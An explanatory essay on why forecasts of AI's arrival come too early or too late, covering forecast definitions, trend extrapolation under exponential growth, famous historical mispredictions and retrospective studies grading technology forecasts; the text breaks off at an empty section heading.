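# Why forecasts of AI's arrival miss in both directions, and the case for double-exponential progress

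## What counts as a wrong forecast of AI's arrival?

AI forecasting means predicting when machines will be able to do particular things. The forecasts that attract the most attention are about human-level AI, which could do the full range of human cognitive work and which many people call artificial general intelligence (AGI). Scientists, company heads and writers have predicted dates for it since 1950, and many of those dates have passed without it arriving. But AI systems have also reached many narrower goals well before most people expected, especially in the last few years.

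That history has led to two claims. The first is that some forecasts of AI's arrival are far too early and others far too late. The second is that technical progress speeds up in a way that people don't intuitively expect. The inventor Ray Kurzweil's version of the second claim, the boldest, is that progress follows a double exponential, a curve on which the growth rate grows exponentially. Testing either claim first requires a way to tell wrong forecasts from right ones, and checking the predicted date against the calendar is often not enough.

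### What the date is a date of

A complete arrival forecast includes a capability, a definition that would let two people who disagree about AI agree on whether a system meets it, and a date or a set of probabilities over dates. Many published forecasts lack the definition. The investor Nathan Benaich ended the nine predictions in his *State of AI Report* of October 2026 with the words "AGI 2027". Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, asked how anyone would mark that a year later. Benaich does mark his own predictions, which is rare. Of his ten from the year before, he counted two as right, five as partly right and three as wrong, and he holds himself to every condition in a prediction, not just the easiest one. But the AGI entry has no conditions. Lee compared it with the median of 2050 from an expert panel, whose definition requires a system better than the top tenth of professionals at 90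 percent of non-physical work, for at most five times the human cost. Because Benaich gave no definition, nobody can tell whether the 23 years between the two dates reflect a disagreement about AI or mostly one about what "AGI" means.

Even people who agree on the capability can mean different things by its arrival. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND report, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) distinguish when a capable system first exists, probably inside the company that built it, from when it is deployed in widely used products and when it measurably changes productivity, jobs or security. These events can be decades apart. American factories adopted electricity two to four decades before productivity rose across the sector, though software spreads much faster, and ChatGPT had 100 million users within two months. So a computer scientist who forecasts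 AGI by 2030 and an economist who forecasts no major effect on labour until 2045 may both be right. In *Quickly, There’s No Time*, the blogger thezvi adds other things people mean by "timelines", including the time until human decisions can no longer change the outcome and the time until everyone is dead. Scoring a forecast of one of these events against the date of another can make a correct forecast look wrong.

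Some forecasts define their target well. The AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, predicts when what it calls an automated coder will arrive. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) defines this as the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. Outsiders would struggle to observe that point, but a forecast of it can still be right or wrong.

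### One date or many

A forecast that gives a single date is hard to judge fairly, because the reader cannot tell what the date represents. It could be the median, the date by which the forecaster thinks arrival is as likely as not, or the mode, the single most likely year. For a technology that does not exist yet, the median is much later than the mode, because the technology can arrive only a few years sooner than expected but may arrive many decades later. Suppose someone gives 2027 a 20 percent chance, more than any other year, and puts even odds on arrival by 2031. If asked for the most likely year, they would say 2027, even though they think there is an 80 percent chance that AI will not arrive that year.

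In *AI 2027*, one of the best-known recent forecasts, Kokotajlo and others (2025) describe a scenario in which AI takes over AI research and becomes superintelligent during 2027. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, notes that the scenario's dates were modal (the most likely dates) and not median (the dates by which the events were as likely as not to have happened). If 2027 ends without superintelligence, that will count against the scenario, but much less than it would against a median forecast of 2027.

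Probabilities over dates remove that ambiguity, but a single outcome barely tests them. In a 2025 survey that Sarma and colleagues cite, a quarter of the experts put 81 percent on AI solving a Millennium Prize Problem (one of seven famous mathematics problems, each with a million-dollar prize) by 2040, and another quarter put only 30 percent on it. If AI solves one by then, the first group will have done better, but the second will not exactly have been wrong, since events with a 30 percent chance happen three times in ten. To test a forecaster's 30 percent estimates, one has to collect many of them and see whether about 30 percent of the predicted events happened. Sarma and colleagues write that the field has no resolved AGI forecasts to check this way.

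Very low probabilities are easier to show wrong. Todd had given AI a 7 percent chance of solving a problem of this sort by December 2027, and after the events of autumn 2026 he calls that estimate "woefully off". He also checked whether the outcomes of formal forecasts he had made from August 2025 onward fell inside the ranges he had stated. Three did, and two fell outside because AI had moved much faster than he allowed for. The sample is tiny, but ranges at least separate ordinary bad luck from a miss, and misses that are mostly in one direction are a sign of bias.

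### From a growth rate to a date

Many arrival forecasts extrapolate a trend. The forecaster picks a measurable quantity, assumes it will keep growing at its past rate, and calculates when it will reach the level that human-level AI supposedly requires. This quantity usually grows exponentially, meaning it multiplies by the same factor over equal periods. The time it takes to double is its doubling time. Moore's law is the standard example. According to Our World in Data's *What is Moore's Law?* (2023), the number of transistors on a chip has doubled about every two years for more than half a century. Fifty years at that rate is 25 doublings, which multiplies the starting number by about 34 million.

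On an ordinary graph, exponential growth looks flat for most of its length and then shoots up at the right-hand edge, wherever the graph ends. A logarithmic plot removes this illusion. Each equal step up its vertical axis multiplies the value by the same factor, so 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 are evenly spaced. Exponential growth becomes a straight line, and a steeper line means a shorter doubling time. Gordon Moore, who later co-founded Intel, drew his original 1965 chart this way. A line that bends upward on such a plot is growing faster than exponentially.

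The plot also changes which gains look big. Todd says he had not fully appreciated that on a log curve, a rise in a test score from 2 to 4 percent is the same size as one from 10 to 20 percent, not one from 10 to 12. This works only well below the ceiling, because a score of 60 percent cannot double. A forecaster who thinks in percentage points will see almost no progress at the bottom of the scale and will expect almost none to follow.

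Now for the date. Say the measure stands at level C today and doubles every d years. After t years it stands at C × 2^(t/d). Set that equal to the required level T, solve for t, and the wait is

t = d × log₂(T/C)

The logarithm is the number of doublings needed to reach the target. A target eight times the present level is three doublings away, so reaching it takes six years if each doubling takes two years.

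A forecaster can have the growth rate right but misjudge the threshold T by a factor of 1,000, which is easy to do when nobody has built human-level AI. A factor of 1,000 is about ten doublings, so the forecast date is off by about 20 years if the measure doubles every two years, but by only about 3.3 years if it doubles every four months. The date is too early if the threshold was set too low and too late if it was set too high. The same misjudgment of what human-level AI requires therefore produces a much smaller error in the date when the measure grows quickly.

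An error in the doubling time grows with the number of doublings left, whereas an error in the threshold adds or removes a fixed number of doublings however distant the target is. Ten doublings take 3.3 years at four months each and five years at six months each, a difference of 1.7 years. With thirty doublings to go, the difference is five years.

In April 2026, Kokotajlo and colleagues changed both the threshold and the doubling time in their forecast. Their measure is the time horizon, the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that an AI system completes at a stated success rate. The research nonprofit METR publishes it for software tasks. Kokotajlo cut the horizon he thought an automated coder would need, at 80 percent success, from three years to one, and cut the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4. Todd reports that the best systems reached three hours on this measure that same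 month. At 2,000 working hours to the year, multiplying the number of doublings still needed by the doubling time gives a wait of about 5 years with the old numbers and about 3.1 with the new ones. The lower threshold accounts for nine months of the difference and the faster doubling for fourteen. Kokotajlo's actual median moved less, from late 2029 to mid-2028, because the group's model includes factors that this calculation omits.

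The threshold, T, is not well known. By August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, were calling it unclear which time horizon corresponds to an automated coder, or whether any finite one does. If none does, T has no value and the formula has no answer. They also began to use other quantities, such as how much AI speeds up the engineers at AI companies.

The rate of progress has been just as hard to estimate. In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, found that measured progress had run at about 65 percent of the pace in their scenario. At that pace, the takeoff they had set within 2027 would stretch from late 2027 to mid-2029. Nine months later the correction went the other way. METR estimated that progress at the AI company Anthropic was running at about twice its historical rate, and Lifland, Halstead and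 colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, moved their dates for a superhuman AI researcher forward into 2027. METR would not be surprised by any multiple from 1.3 to 3. As a rough illustration, that range would shorten a wait of 3.3 years to between 1.1 and 2.6 years. Outsiders can do little to narrow the range because Anthropic redacted the most important evidence, as Mother Jones reported in *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026).

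Whether a forecast looks wrong also depends on what is measured. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam objects that METR's horizons come from benchmark tasks that a machine can mark as passed or failed, which favours tidy problems over messy ones. Data from OpenAI and Google on real work inside those companies show a much shorter horizon, and OpenAI's grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than an extrapolation of METR's chart would predict. If Naam is right, today's horizon is shorter and its doubling time longer than the benchmark forecasters think, and both imply a later arrival. Other measures understate progress. Todd sees no large effect on employment or GDP so far, so someone who judged AI by either would have noticed hardly any progress while its score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, rose from 40 to 94 percent.

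Errors of this sort can also cancel. A threshold set too high and a growth rate set too fast may together produce the right year, so one accurate date is weak evidence for the method behind it. The formula also uses a constant doubling time, d, so its dates will be too late if the doubling time shrinks, as it does under double-exponential or hyperbolic growth (the latter reaches infinity at a finite date), and too early if growth stalls.

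### Early errors show first

A forecast of human-level AI by 2000 was plainly wrong by 2001. A forecast for 2060 may be too late, but nobody can prove that unless human-level AI arrives before then. Until it arrives, the only forecast dates that can be proven wrong are those that were too early, and this would be true even if most forecasters had been far too cautious.

People disagree about whether AI has already arrived. In September 2026 Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker NVIDIA, declared that "AGI has arrived", but he gave no definition or test, as the AGI Society noted in *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026). Earlier that year, Chen, Belkin and colleagues had answered yes to the question in the title of their *Nature* article, *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?* (2026). Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus reply in *Rumors of AGI’s arrival have been greatly exaggerated*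 that such claims confuse benchmark scores with flexibility in the real world. In late November the AI researcher Yann LeCun was still objecting that no AI has fully mastered driving, which most teenagers learn in 20 hours, NDTV reported in *AI's Mathematical Feat Sparks Superintelligence Debate Between Elon Musk, AI 'Godfather'* (2026).

For now, we can best look for forecasts that were too late among milestones, which are narrower achievements that people can check. Todd reports that in a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median forecast for when AI would solve an unsolved problem on the level of the Millennium Prizes was about 2054. OpenAI claimed a solution to one of the prize problems, the Navier–Stokes problem, in September 2026. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and the company's model Claude had proved another,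 the Riemann hypothesis. The proof is 17 million lines long and written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step of an argument. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, reports that independent mathematicians ran several proof-checkers over it and found every step valid. The prize rules require publication and at least two more years of scrutiny, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Him Solve Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), so a strict judge would wait until the end of 2028. If either result stands, AI reached the milestone about two years after the survey, when the median researcher had expected it to take nearly thirty.

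Milestones can also skew the count, but in the opposite direction from the old dates for human-level AI. If a forecast's date is still ahead, the forecast can only have failed so far because the milestone came early. A check in 2026 of recent long-range forecasts will therefore find only errors of caution, while the old dates for human-level AI contain only errors of haste. Neither set alone can show which way forecasters lean. To find out, someone has to choose the forecasts before looking at the outcomes, and count both the dates that passed with nothing built and the milestones reached before their dates.

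## Which famous forecasts came too early, and which too late?

Most of the AI forecasts remembered as too early were made in the 1950s and 1960s, mostly by founders of the field. The famous forecasts that were too late are mainly about flight and nuclear power, with a recent one about the board game Go. Writers on AI constantly repeat both sets, often without checking them. Some quotations are misdated or missing their context, and the supposed speaker of one denied saying it.

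### Dates that passed

In 1950, the mathematician Alan Turing published the first well-known date for AI's arrival. His paper "Computing Machinery and Intelligence" describes an imitation game in which an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and has to say which is which. Turing believed that in about fifty years, a computer with a memory of about a billion binary digits would play so well that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 percent chance of being right after five minutes of questioning. Guessing gives 50 percent, so the target was fairly modest. *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2014) shortens the forecast to a 30 percent pass rate by 2000, omitting the five-minute limit.

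Turing was right about the memory. A billion binary digits is 125 megabytes, roughly what a home computer had in 2000, but no program of that time could play the game that well. In 2025 Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen of the University of California, San Diego, reported that when they told OpenAI's GPT-4.5 to adopt a persona, interrogators took it for the human in 73 percent of five-minute games. What Turing expected to take fifty years therefore took at most 75, and he was predicting success in a short conversation, which requires much less than human-level AI.

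Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI, set a much shorter deadline. He gave a banquet talk to operations researchers in Pittsburgh on 14 November 1957 and published it with his colleague Allen Newell as *Heuristic Problem Solving* (Simon and Newell, 1958). The paper predicted that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion, unless the rules barred it, would discover and prove an important new theorem, and would write music that critics accepted as having considerable aesthetic value. It also predicted that most theories in psychology would take the form of computer programs. Simon based these forecasts on what programs could already do and how fast the research was moving. In a passage that appears in Conversable Economist's *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020), he listed one computer that designed small electric motors for a manufacturer, one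 that played a "pretty fair" game of checkers, several that knew the rudiments of chess, and one at the University of Illinois that composed music.

IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, in May 1997, so that prediction took nearly forty years to come true. It is harder to tell whether the theorem prediction has come true. In 1996 a program proved the Robbins conjecture, an open problem in algebra, but someone who thinks an important theorem has to be a famous one, such as the Riemann hypothesis, could say in 2026 that it hasn't. Simon did not think he had failed. The year after Deep Blue's win, a philosopher emailed him to ask where he had published the chess prediction. In their exchange, *citation needed for your prediction about chess* (Rapaport and Simon, 1998), Simon called the predictions "a highly successful exercise in futurology" and said he would make them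 again for the same reasons. That is defensible if the question is what computers would eventually do, but he had given a deadline, and the chess prediction missed it by thirty years.

Simon's other famous forecast was that within twenty years machines would be able to do "any work that a man can do". People usually date it to 1965, but Muehlhauser (2016), who traced many early predictions to their original sources for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, dates it to 1960. He also doubts that Simon meant human-level AI, because Simon added that people would keep a comparative advantage in rough physical surroundings, some kinds of problem solving and face-to-face service.

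The context is only a weak defense of Simon's forecast, though. People would have a comparative advantage even if machines did everything better, because it lies in whatever work they are least outmatched at. Simon was explaining how people and machines would divide up the jobs, but his claim about what machines would be able to do was still false in 1980, and also in 1985, the later possible deadline.

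Marvin Minsky, another founder, wrote in 1967 that within a generation "few compartments of intellect will remain outside the machine's realm". If a generation is 25 to 30 years, he was wrong by the late 1990s. The Minsky quotation that people like best comes from a 1970 article in *Life* magazine, in which the journalist Brad Darrach wrote that Minsky expected a machine with the general intelligence of an average person in three to eight years, able to read Shakespeare, grease a car and play office politics. Minsky wrote a long rebuttal and later said Darrach had made the quotation up. Muehlhauser gives good reasons to doubt the article. Darrach misspelled the robot's name, called Turing "Ronald", and claimed that the robot could travel about the Moon alone for months when it could barely get down a straight corridor. Minsky later said he had been a realist who thought it could take anything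 from four to four hundred years, but Muehlhauser found no record of him saying so before 1981.

I. J. Good, a mathematician and cryptologist, gave ranges, which few of the others did. In 1959 he guessed that "a really useful artificial brain" would take 20 years, give or take a factor of 1.5, so it would arrive between 1972 and 1989. In 1970 he estimated that an ultraintelligent machine, one far better than any person at every intellectual activity, would arrive in 1994, give or take ten years. The two targets differ slightly, but Good expected the first to lead quickly to the second. His central date was 20 years away in 1959 and 24 years away in 1970.

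The recent forecasts that came too early were about particular jobs. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, whose work on neural networks underlies modern AI, told a conference in Toronto that people should stop training radiologists because AI would outperform them within five years (by 2021), or perhaps ten (by late 2026). The *New York Times* reported in 2025 that the Mayo Clinic employed over 50 percent more radiologists than in 2016. Hinton told the newspaper that he had been thinking only of reading images, and that he was wrong about the timing but right about the direction.

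Tesla CEO Elon Musk said in April 2019 that the company would have more than a million robotaxis on the road the next year, but it had none in 2020. Waymo and other companies now run driverless taxis in some cities, but in November 2026 Yann LeCun still objected that no AI had fully mastered driving.

### From a few tasks to all of them

Simon extrapolated from a handful of programs when he claimed that machines would soon handle every kind of problem that people do. According to the histories Muehlhauser read, two beliefs made this extrapolation seem reasonable. Many early AI researchers thought that understanding great chess playing would mean understanding human thought. They also expected to learn within a few years how the mind works, and then to be able to copy it.

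The first belief is flawed because a computer can do a task by a method that is useless for anything else. The roboticist Rodney Brooks gives chess as an example, according to Boing Boing's *Distinguished scientist on the mistakes pundits make when they predict the future* (2017). Somebody who plays chess well will probably also do well at a variant with different rules, whereas a chess program is likely to fail. People see the machine perform well and assume it has the understanding a person would need to do the same. That assumption would also explain Hinton's mistake, since a radiologist who reads scans well can usually do the rest of the job.

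In *There's no fire alarm for artificial general intelligence*, the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky (2017) adds a selection effect. Nobody knows in advance how hard a task is for a machine, so the first impressive tasks that machines manage will tend to be the ones whose difficulty people had most overestimated. A success shows both that AI has improved and that the task was easier than it looked, and an observer who forgets the second part will expect too much. Yudkowsky thinks Deep Blue's win taught us mostly about chess. He took AlphaGo, which later won at Go, more seriously as a sign of general progress because its methods were less specific to the game.

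Some people saw the problem at the time. At a panel discussion in 1961, Minsky said it was possible, although he doubted it, that the IBM 704 could be as intelligent as a person in fairly broad areas if it had more memory. A 2015 smartphone was about 2.9 million times faster than the 704. Minsky also bet that the 704 would eventually read handwriting faster than people do. John Pierce, a research director at Bell Labs who said he was no expert on computers, asked how long he would have to wait and whether he would live to see it.

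Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher, attacked the field's methods at length in a 1965 report for RAND, and Muehlhauser judges his criticisms largely correct, for roughly the right reasons. Armstrong and colleagues think the founders of AI should have been much more reliable than Dreyfus by any reasonable measure, and yet he did better. But *AI prediction case study 2*, an essay about Dreyfus, argues that people had many reasons to reject his predictions in 1965 and that outsiders' predictions are usually wrong. It therefore concludes only that the computer scientists should have been less certain.

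A forecaster's field of expertise may matter more. In the Chessprogramming wiki's *Herbert Simon*, someone who had read about the chess program behind Simon's forecast recalls laughing at the forecast "because I knew too much about chess", though he or she dates the talk to 1956, a year too early. The sceptic understood how much of chess the program left out, even though Simon understood the program better than most people. Hinton, similarly, was an expert on neural networks but an outsider to radiology. Two cases are not much evidence, and people who know a task well can make the opposite mistake of predicting that AI will take longer than it does.

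### Decades that turned out to be years

Wilbur Wright said in a 1908 speech in Paris that he had told his brother Orville in 1901 that people would not fly for fifty years. The brothers flew in December 1903. The story rests on Wilbur's memory seven years later, and he told it to explain why he no longer made predictions. It is easy to believe, because their glider had produced much less lift in the summer of 1901 than they had calculated, and nobody at the time knew more about the difficulties of building an aeroplane than they did.

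In September 1933 Ernest Rutherford, who had discovered the atomic nucleus, dismissed the idea of getting useful power from the transformation of atoms as "moonshine". He was talking about the experiments he knew, in which physicists bombarded atoms with particles. Yudkowsky suggests that to someone doing this work, people who talked of atomic power might have seemed not to appreciate how hard it was. He describes Rutherford's remark as being about fission, but fission wasn't discovered until the end of 1938.

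Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist then in London, read about Rutherford's speech in a newspaper. By his own later account, it annoyed him, and he began looking for a way around the problem. He realised that if an atom gave off two neutrons whenever it absorbed one, those neutrons could set off more atoms and keep the reaction going. Neither he nor Rutherford knew of an element that would work, but Szilard thought it was worth looking for one, and in 1934 he applied for a patent on the chain reaction.

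Yudkowsky writes that in 1939, after the discovery of fission, Enrico Fermi was 90 percent confident that a chain reaction in uranium was impossible, three years before he ran the first one himself in Chicago. Szilard, who was involved in the discussions, remembered Fermi calling a chain reaction a remote possibility and then putting it at about 10 percent. The odds are the same in both accounts, but a 10 percent chance sounds much less foolish, and one such event happening is weak evidence that the estimate was bad. Yudkowsky also believes that Fermi said in 1940 that nuclear power was fifty years away, but he admits that he didn't keep the citation, so that claim shouldn't count as evidence.

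The most recent case is from AI. In 2014 Rémi Coulom, who had written one of the strongest Go programs, told *Wired* that it might take ten years for a program to beat a top player without a head start, though he added that he didn't like making predictions. AlphaGo, from the London company DeepMind, beat the European champion in October 2015 and Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world, in March 2016. Coulom knew how hard it was to improve his own program, but he couldn't have known how far DeepMind would get by adding large neural networks to the kind of search that programs like his already used.

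All four forecasters were practitioners, and three were among the best in the world in their fields. Wright and Rutherford seem to have judged by the results they were getting, while Coulom could not see the work that would prove him wrong. Outsiders could be even later. According to Yudkowsky, eminent people were still calling heavier-than-air flight impossible four years after the Wrights had flown, because the news spread so slowly.

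The science fiction writer Arthur C. Clarke divided mistakes like these into two kinds in his 1962 book *Profiles of the Future*. In a failure of nerve, someone has all the facts they need but won't accept what they imply. In a failure of imagination, someone reasons correctly from the known facts but doesn't allow for the most important one, which is still undiscovered. Clarke counted Rutherford's mistake as a failure of imagination, because in 1933 nobody knew of a nuclear reaction that would release more energy than it took to start. Coulom's is harder to classify, because the decisive results did not exist in 2014, but neural networks were already improving fast at other tasks, and he allowed that he might be wrong.

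Both of Clarke's failures make a forecast too late, so neither describes Simon's mistake. The first of Clarke's three laws doesn't describe it either, because it covers only whether something is possible, not when it will happen. According to that law, which Brooks quotes in MIT Technology Review's *The seven deadly sins of AI predictions*, a distinguished but elderly scientist who calls something possible is almost certainly right, and one who calls it impossible is very probably wrong. Simon did well by that standard, since a computer chess champion was possible.

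Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, made a similar distinction in a 1963 article that Muehlhauser quotes. He thought forecasts were usually too conservative, because people extrapolate in a straight line although science and technology tend to grow exponentially. He also thought people can't foresee sudden changes of direction, so they predict faster trains but not the aeroplane.

Yet Shannon was one of the more cautious people in the field. In the same article he wrote that machines smarter than people were "a long way in the future", if they ever came. He believed in exponential growth but still expected a long wait because he thought the target was so far off. He put the brain at ten billion neurons (the real figure is about 86 billion), when the largest simulated networks had a few thousand. Closing that gap would take more than twenty doublings, and Shannon added that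 even with enough components, nobody would know how to connect them.

### How far away it feels

Yudkowsky uses the stories of Wright and Fermi to argue that a breakthrough can look distant even to the people about to make it. When researchers say that something is fifty years away, he thinks, they often just mean that they can't see how to do it, which feels the same whether the breakthrough is fifty years away or two. If they are equally likely to say "fifty years" in both cases, hearing it shouldn't change anyone's estimate of which case they are in. Such forecasts are sometimes right, since people also said that flight was decades away when it really was.

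A reader's comment under the essay shows that this can happen without anyone making a mistake. Suppose you roll a 20-sided die until you get a 1. The expected number of further rolls is always 20, even just before the roll that ends it. Similarly, if an invention has a 2 percent chance of arriving each year, the expected wait is always fifty years, but there is about a 4 percent chance it will arrive within two. So if 25 people correctly gave fifty years as the expected wait, on average one of them would see the invention arrive within two years, as Wilbur Wright did.

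Yudkowsky has other reasons for expecting forecasts to put AI's arrival too late. A breakthrough depends on what the best-informed people know, but most people judge how close it is by what they know themselves. Tools also improve. When Yudkowsky asked on Twitter how old a machine learning result had to be before one graduate student could reproduce it in a week, the most common answer was five years. But researchers at the frontier always work on whatever is difficult with current tools, so their work never starts to feel easy.

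Yudkowsky once asked a panel of well-known AI researchers, who had mostly agreed that AGI was very far off, to name the least impressive thing they were very confident AI could not do within two years. After a silence, two of them answered. One named a robot that could put away the dishes from a dishwasher without breaking them. The other named a score of 80 or 90 percent on Winograd schemas, which test whether a program can work out what a pronoun refers to. The best systems then scored 50 to 60 percent, and a few months later a result of about 70 percent appeared. Yudkowsky acknowledges that the prediction had not failed, but nearly half the gap had closed in a fraction of the two years.

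This is a good argument against trusting a researcher's sense of difficulty. It is weaker against forecasts that extrapolate a measured trend. Several groups now publish such forecasts, though Yudkowsky said he was not seeing them in 2017. But Yudkowsky also says that three months before the first chain reaction, Fermi no longer thought it was far off, because by then he knew how to do it. So the people closest to a breakthrough may get some warning, even if no one else does.

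Yudkowsky also argues that there will never be a public moment when everyone agrees AGI is close. He compares this to a 1968 experiment in which Bibb Latané and John Darley let smoke into a room where students were filling in a questionnaire. Students who were alone reported the smoke 75 percent of the time, but five of eight groups of three did nothing. Yudkowsky thinks a fire alarm gets people out of a building mainly because it makes leaving socially acceptable. He thinks AI will have no such alarm, because people can always dispute what any advance means.

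Grace (2021), writing for the research group AI Impacts, agrees with about half of this but not with the part about fire alarms. In a filmed rerun of the smoke experiment, the participant sitting among calm actors stayed put even though an alarm was also ringing. Grace thinks people usually respond to danger more gradually. One person mentions a smell, another agrees, and a third goes to look. She gives the ozone layer as an example. A 1976 report by the US National Academy of Sciences seems to have led to bans on the chemicals responsible, but a smaller number of people must already have been worried for anyone to write it. She expects the evidence about AI, and people's reactions to it, to keep changing until AGI arrives.

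Grace doesn't discuss Wright or Fermi, and her reply is more about how people respond to risk than how well they can date a breakthrough. But it also bears on dating, because forecasters can learn along the way if the evidence keeps changing. Later events support each view in part. Kokotajlo's group moved its dates several times in 2026 as new measurements came in, as Grace would expect. When Jensen Huang declared that AGI had arrived, others disagreed, much as Yudkowsky predicted.

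### The forecasts nobody retells

People retell these forecasts because they were so wrong, and they rarely retell one that was off by two years. So a longer list of famous mistakes would not show how often forecasts come too early or too late. To work that out, we would need to count all the forecasts people made, including the accurate ones.

That number is hard to recover for early AI. Muehlhauser found that the vast majority of early publications contain no estimate of when human-level AI would arrive, and he suspects that sceptical researchers had less reason to write about it. In a 1972 survey of 67 British and American computer scientists, 42 percent thought it was more than fifty years away, so the famous optimists may not have been typical. The optimists also influenced one another. Minsky said in 1961 that he believed Simon and his colleagues shared his views. If several people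 were wrong because they all thought chess was the key to intelligence, their forecasts are closer to one mistake than to several.

The late forecasts have a different problem because writers found them by starting from technologies that worked and looking back for someone who had doubted them. Scientists have also dismissed many ideas that never worked. Armstrong and colleagues point out that the law of conservation of energy amounts to a prediction that every perpetual motion machine will fail, and so far every one has. Rutherford's remark about atomic power is famous because he was wrong. To know how often scientists are wrong when they call something impossible, we would also have to count the times they were right, as with perpetual motion machines.

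## How accurate are technology forecasts when all of them are counted?

A few researchers have taken lists or archives of old technology forecasts and graded every one they could, counting the accurate forecasts along with the famous mistakes. The share they judged correct ranges from under 10 percent to nearly 90 percent. Some of that variation comes from differences in the forecasters and the technologies, but much of it comes from how strictly the researchers defined a correct forecast.

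### A hundred innovations for the year 2000

In 1967 the nuclear strategist and futurist Herman Kahn and his colleague Anthony Wiener published *The Year 2000*, which lists a hundred technical innovations they considered very likely in the last third of the century. Albright (2002), in *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, reviewed the whole list with a panel of eight experts from industry and universities. According to Muehlhauser (2016), in *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from "The Year 2000"*, each judge worked alone and graded every forecast from 1 to 5. A 1 or 2 meant the innovation had arrived, a 3 meant "not yet", and a 4 or 5 meant the forecast was wrong or absurd. About 45 percent of the forecasts counted as accurate, with an average grade of 2 or better.

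The judges gave their best grades to cheap worldwide communication, widespread business use of computers, and satellite broadcasts to people's homes. They gave their worst to human hibernation and mining with nuclear explosives. About 80 percent of the forecasts in computing and communications were right, compared with fewer than half in the other fields. Albright thinks this is because computers and communications were already getting steadily better and cheaper in 1967, so forecasters had a trend to follow.

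Kahn and Wiener were much more confident than a 45 percent hit rate justifies. They wrote that they would probably agree with 90 to 95 percent of the estimates on their list. It isn't obvious that they meant 90 to 95 percent of the innovations would arrive, but Muehlhauser thinks they did, because they called a second list of 25 "less likely" innovations even bets, give or take a factor of five. That range runs from odds of 1 to 5 to odds of 5 to 1, or a probability between 17 and 83 percent. If the hundred innovations on the first list were likelier than that, Kahn and Wiener must have given each of them more than 83 percent.

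All their misses were in the same direction, partly because of how the list was defined. It contains only things expected to exist by 2000, so a forecast could fail only if the thing came later or never. An innovation that arrived in 1970 would have counted as a hit, even though someone who says "by 2000" about something three years away has done little to predict when it will arrive.

### Counting forecasts that were too late

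To find forecasts that were too late, a grader also has to mark a forecast wrong when the event comes much sooner than predicted. Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues (2013) did this in *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts*, using a rule that Kott and Perconti (2018) explain in *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon*. A forecast succeeded if the event happened within 30 percent of the forecast's time span on either side of the predicted year, so a ten-year forecast could be off by three years and a twenty-year forecast by six. About 38 percent of forecasts for the next ten years succeeded, but only 14 percent of those that looked eleven or more years ahead did, even though the rule allowed longer forecasts a larger error.

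Carie Mullins, one of the paper's authors, reported a larger version of the project to the US Department of Defense in 2012. According to New Space Economy's *BryceTech Forecasting Retrospective Analysis and What It Says About Predicting Technology* (2026), analysts extracted 2,279 forecasts from 300 documents and could check 1,055 of them. Forecasts that extrapolated numerical trends did better than those based on opinion. Expert judgment had the best record on whether an event would happen, but numerical methods were better at predicting when. Simon's chess forecast fits this pattern because it was right about the event but wrong about the date.

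Fye and colleagues found that forecasts were as likely to overestimate the wait for an event as to underestimate it. This is the best evidence in these studies against a general bias in either direction. But a wait can't be measured until the event happens. If the comparison left out events that had still not happened, it left out the forecasts that most underestimated the wait, and forecasts as a whole would tend to underestimate it.

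### Weapons for 2020

Kott and Perconti, of the US Army Research Laboratory, found much higher accuracy in long-range forecasts. They took 81 forecasts of what military technology would exist by about 2020 from five sources, including a novel, published between 1991 and 2000. Ten senior Army scientists graded the forecasts in their own fields, and each forecast had at least four graders. A technology counted as available if a complete system anywhere in the world had passed its tests, was on sale or was in use, even experimentally. Graders could give partial credit, and the average grade was 0.76 out of 1.

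Kott and Perconti also tried two looser measures on the same forecasts. 81 percent passed when being half right was enough, and 89 percent passed when a forecast only had to describe an area where research had advanced and was still active. By that last measure, a forecast of fusion power plants by 2000 would also pass, because people are still working on them. Kott and Perconti (2025) presented the work to a NATO audience in *How accurate is forecasting of military technologies?*, where they put the accuracy at "76% or better, depending on how an accurate forecast is defined".

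Kott and Perconti's 76 percent and the 14 percent that Fye and colleagues found are based on different definitions of success. Suppose someone predicted in 1996 that a weapon would exist in 2020, and it appeared in 2001. Kott and Perconti would count that as a success because the weapon existed by the deadline. Fye and colleagues would count it as a failure because the predicted date was nineteen years too late, and their rule allows a 24-year forecast to be off by only about seven years.

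Kott and Perconti made the Army study's test harder for forecasters by removing qualifiers such as "if research goes well" and by publishing in 2018, before the deadline had passed. But they also made it easier by dropping statements that were too vague to grade. They worked for an organisation that does long-term research, and they concluded that long-term forecasts are useful for managing it. Their grades could still be right, but independent judges would have been more convincing.

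As in Albright's study, accuracy varied with the type of technology. Forecasts about sensing, cyber warfare and command systems averaged 0.87, whereas forecasts about weapons, armour and vehicles averaged 0.65. The worst group, weapons aimed at targets in direct view, averaged 0.50. A few forecasts in that group said that something would *not* exist, so they could fail by being too cautious. One source predicted an electromagnetic gun on an aircraft, while another predicted no such guns on aircraft or on the ground.

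### Science fiction writers and professional futurists

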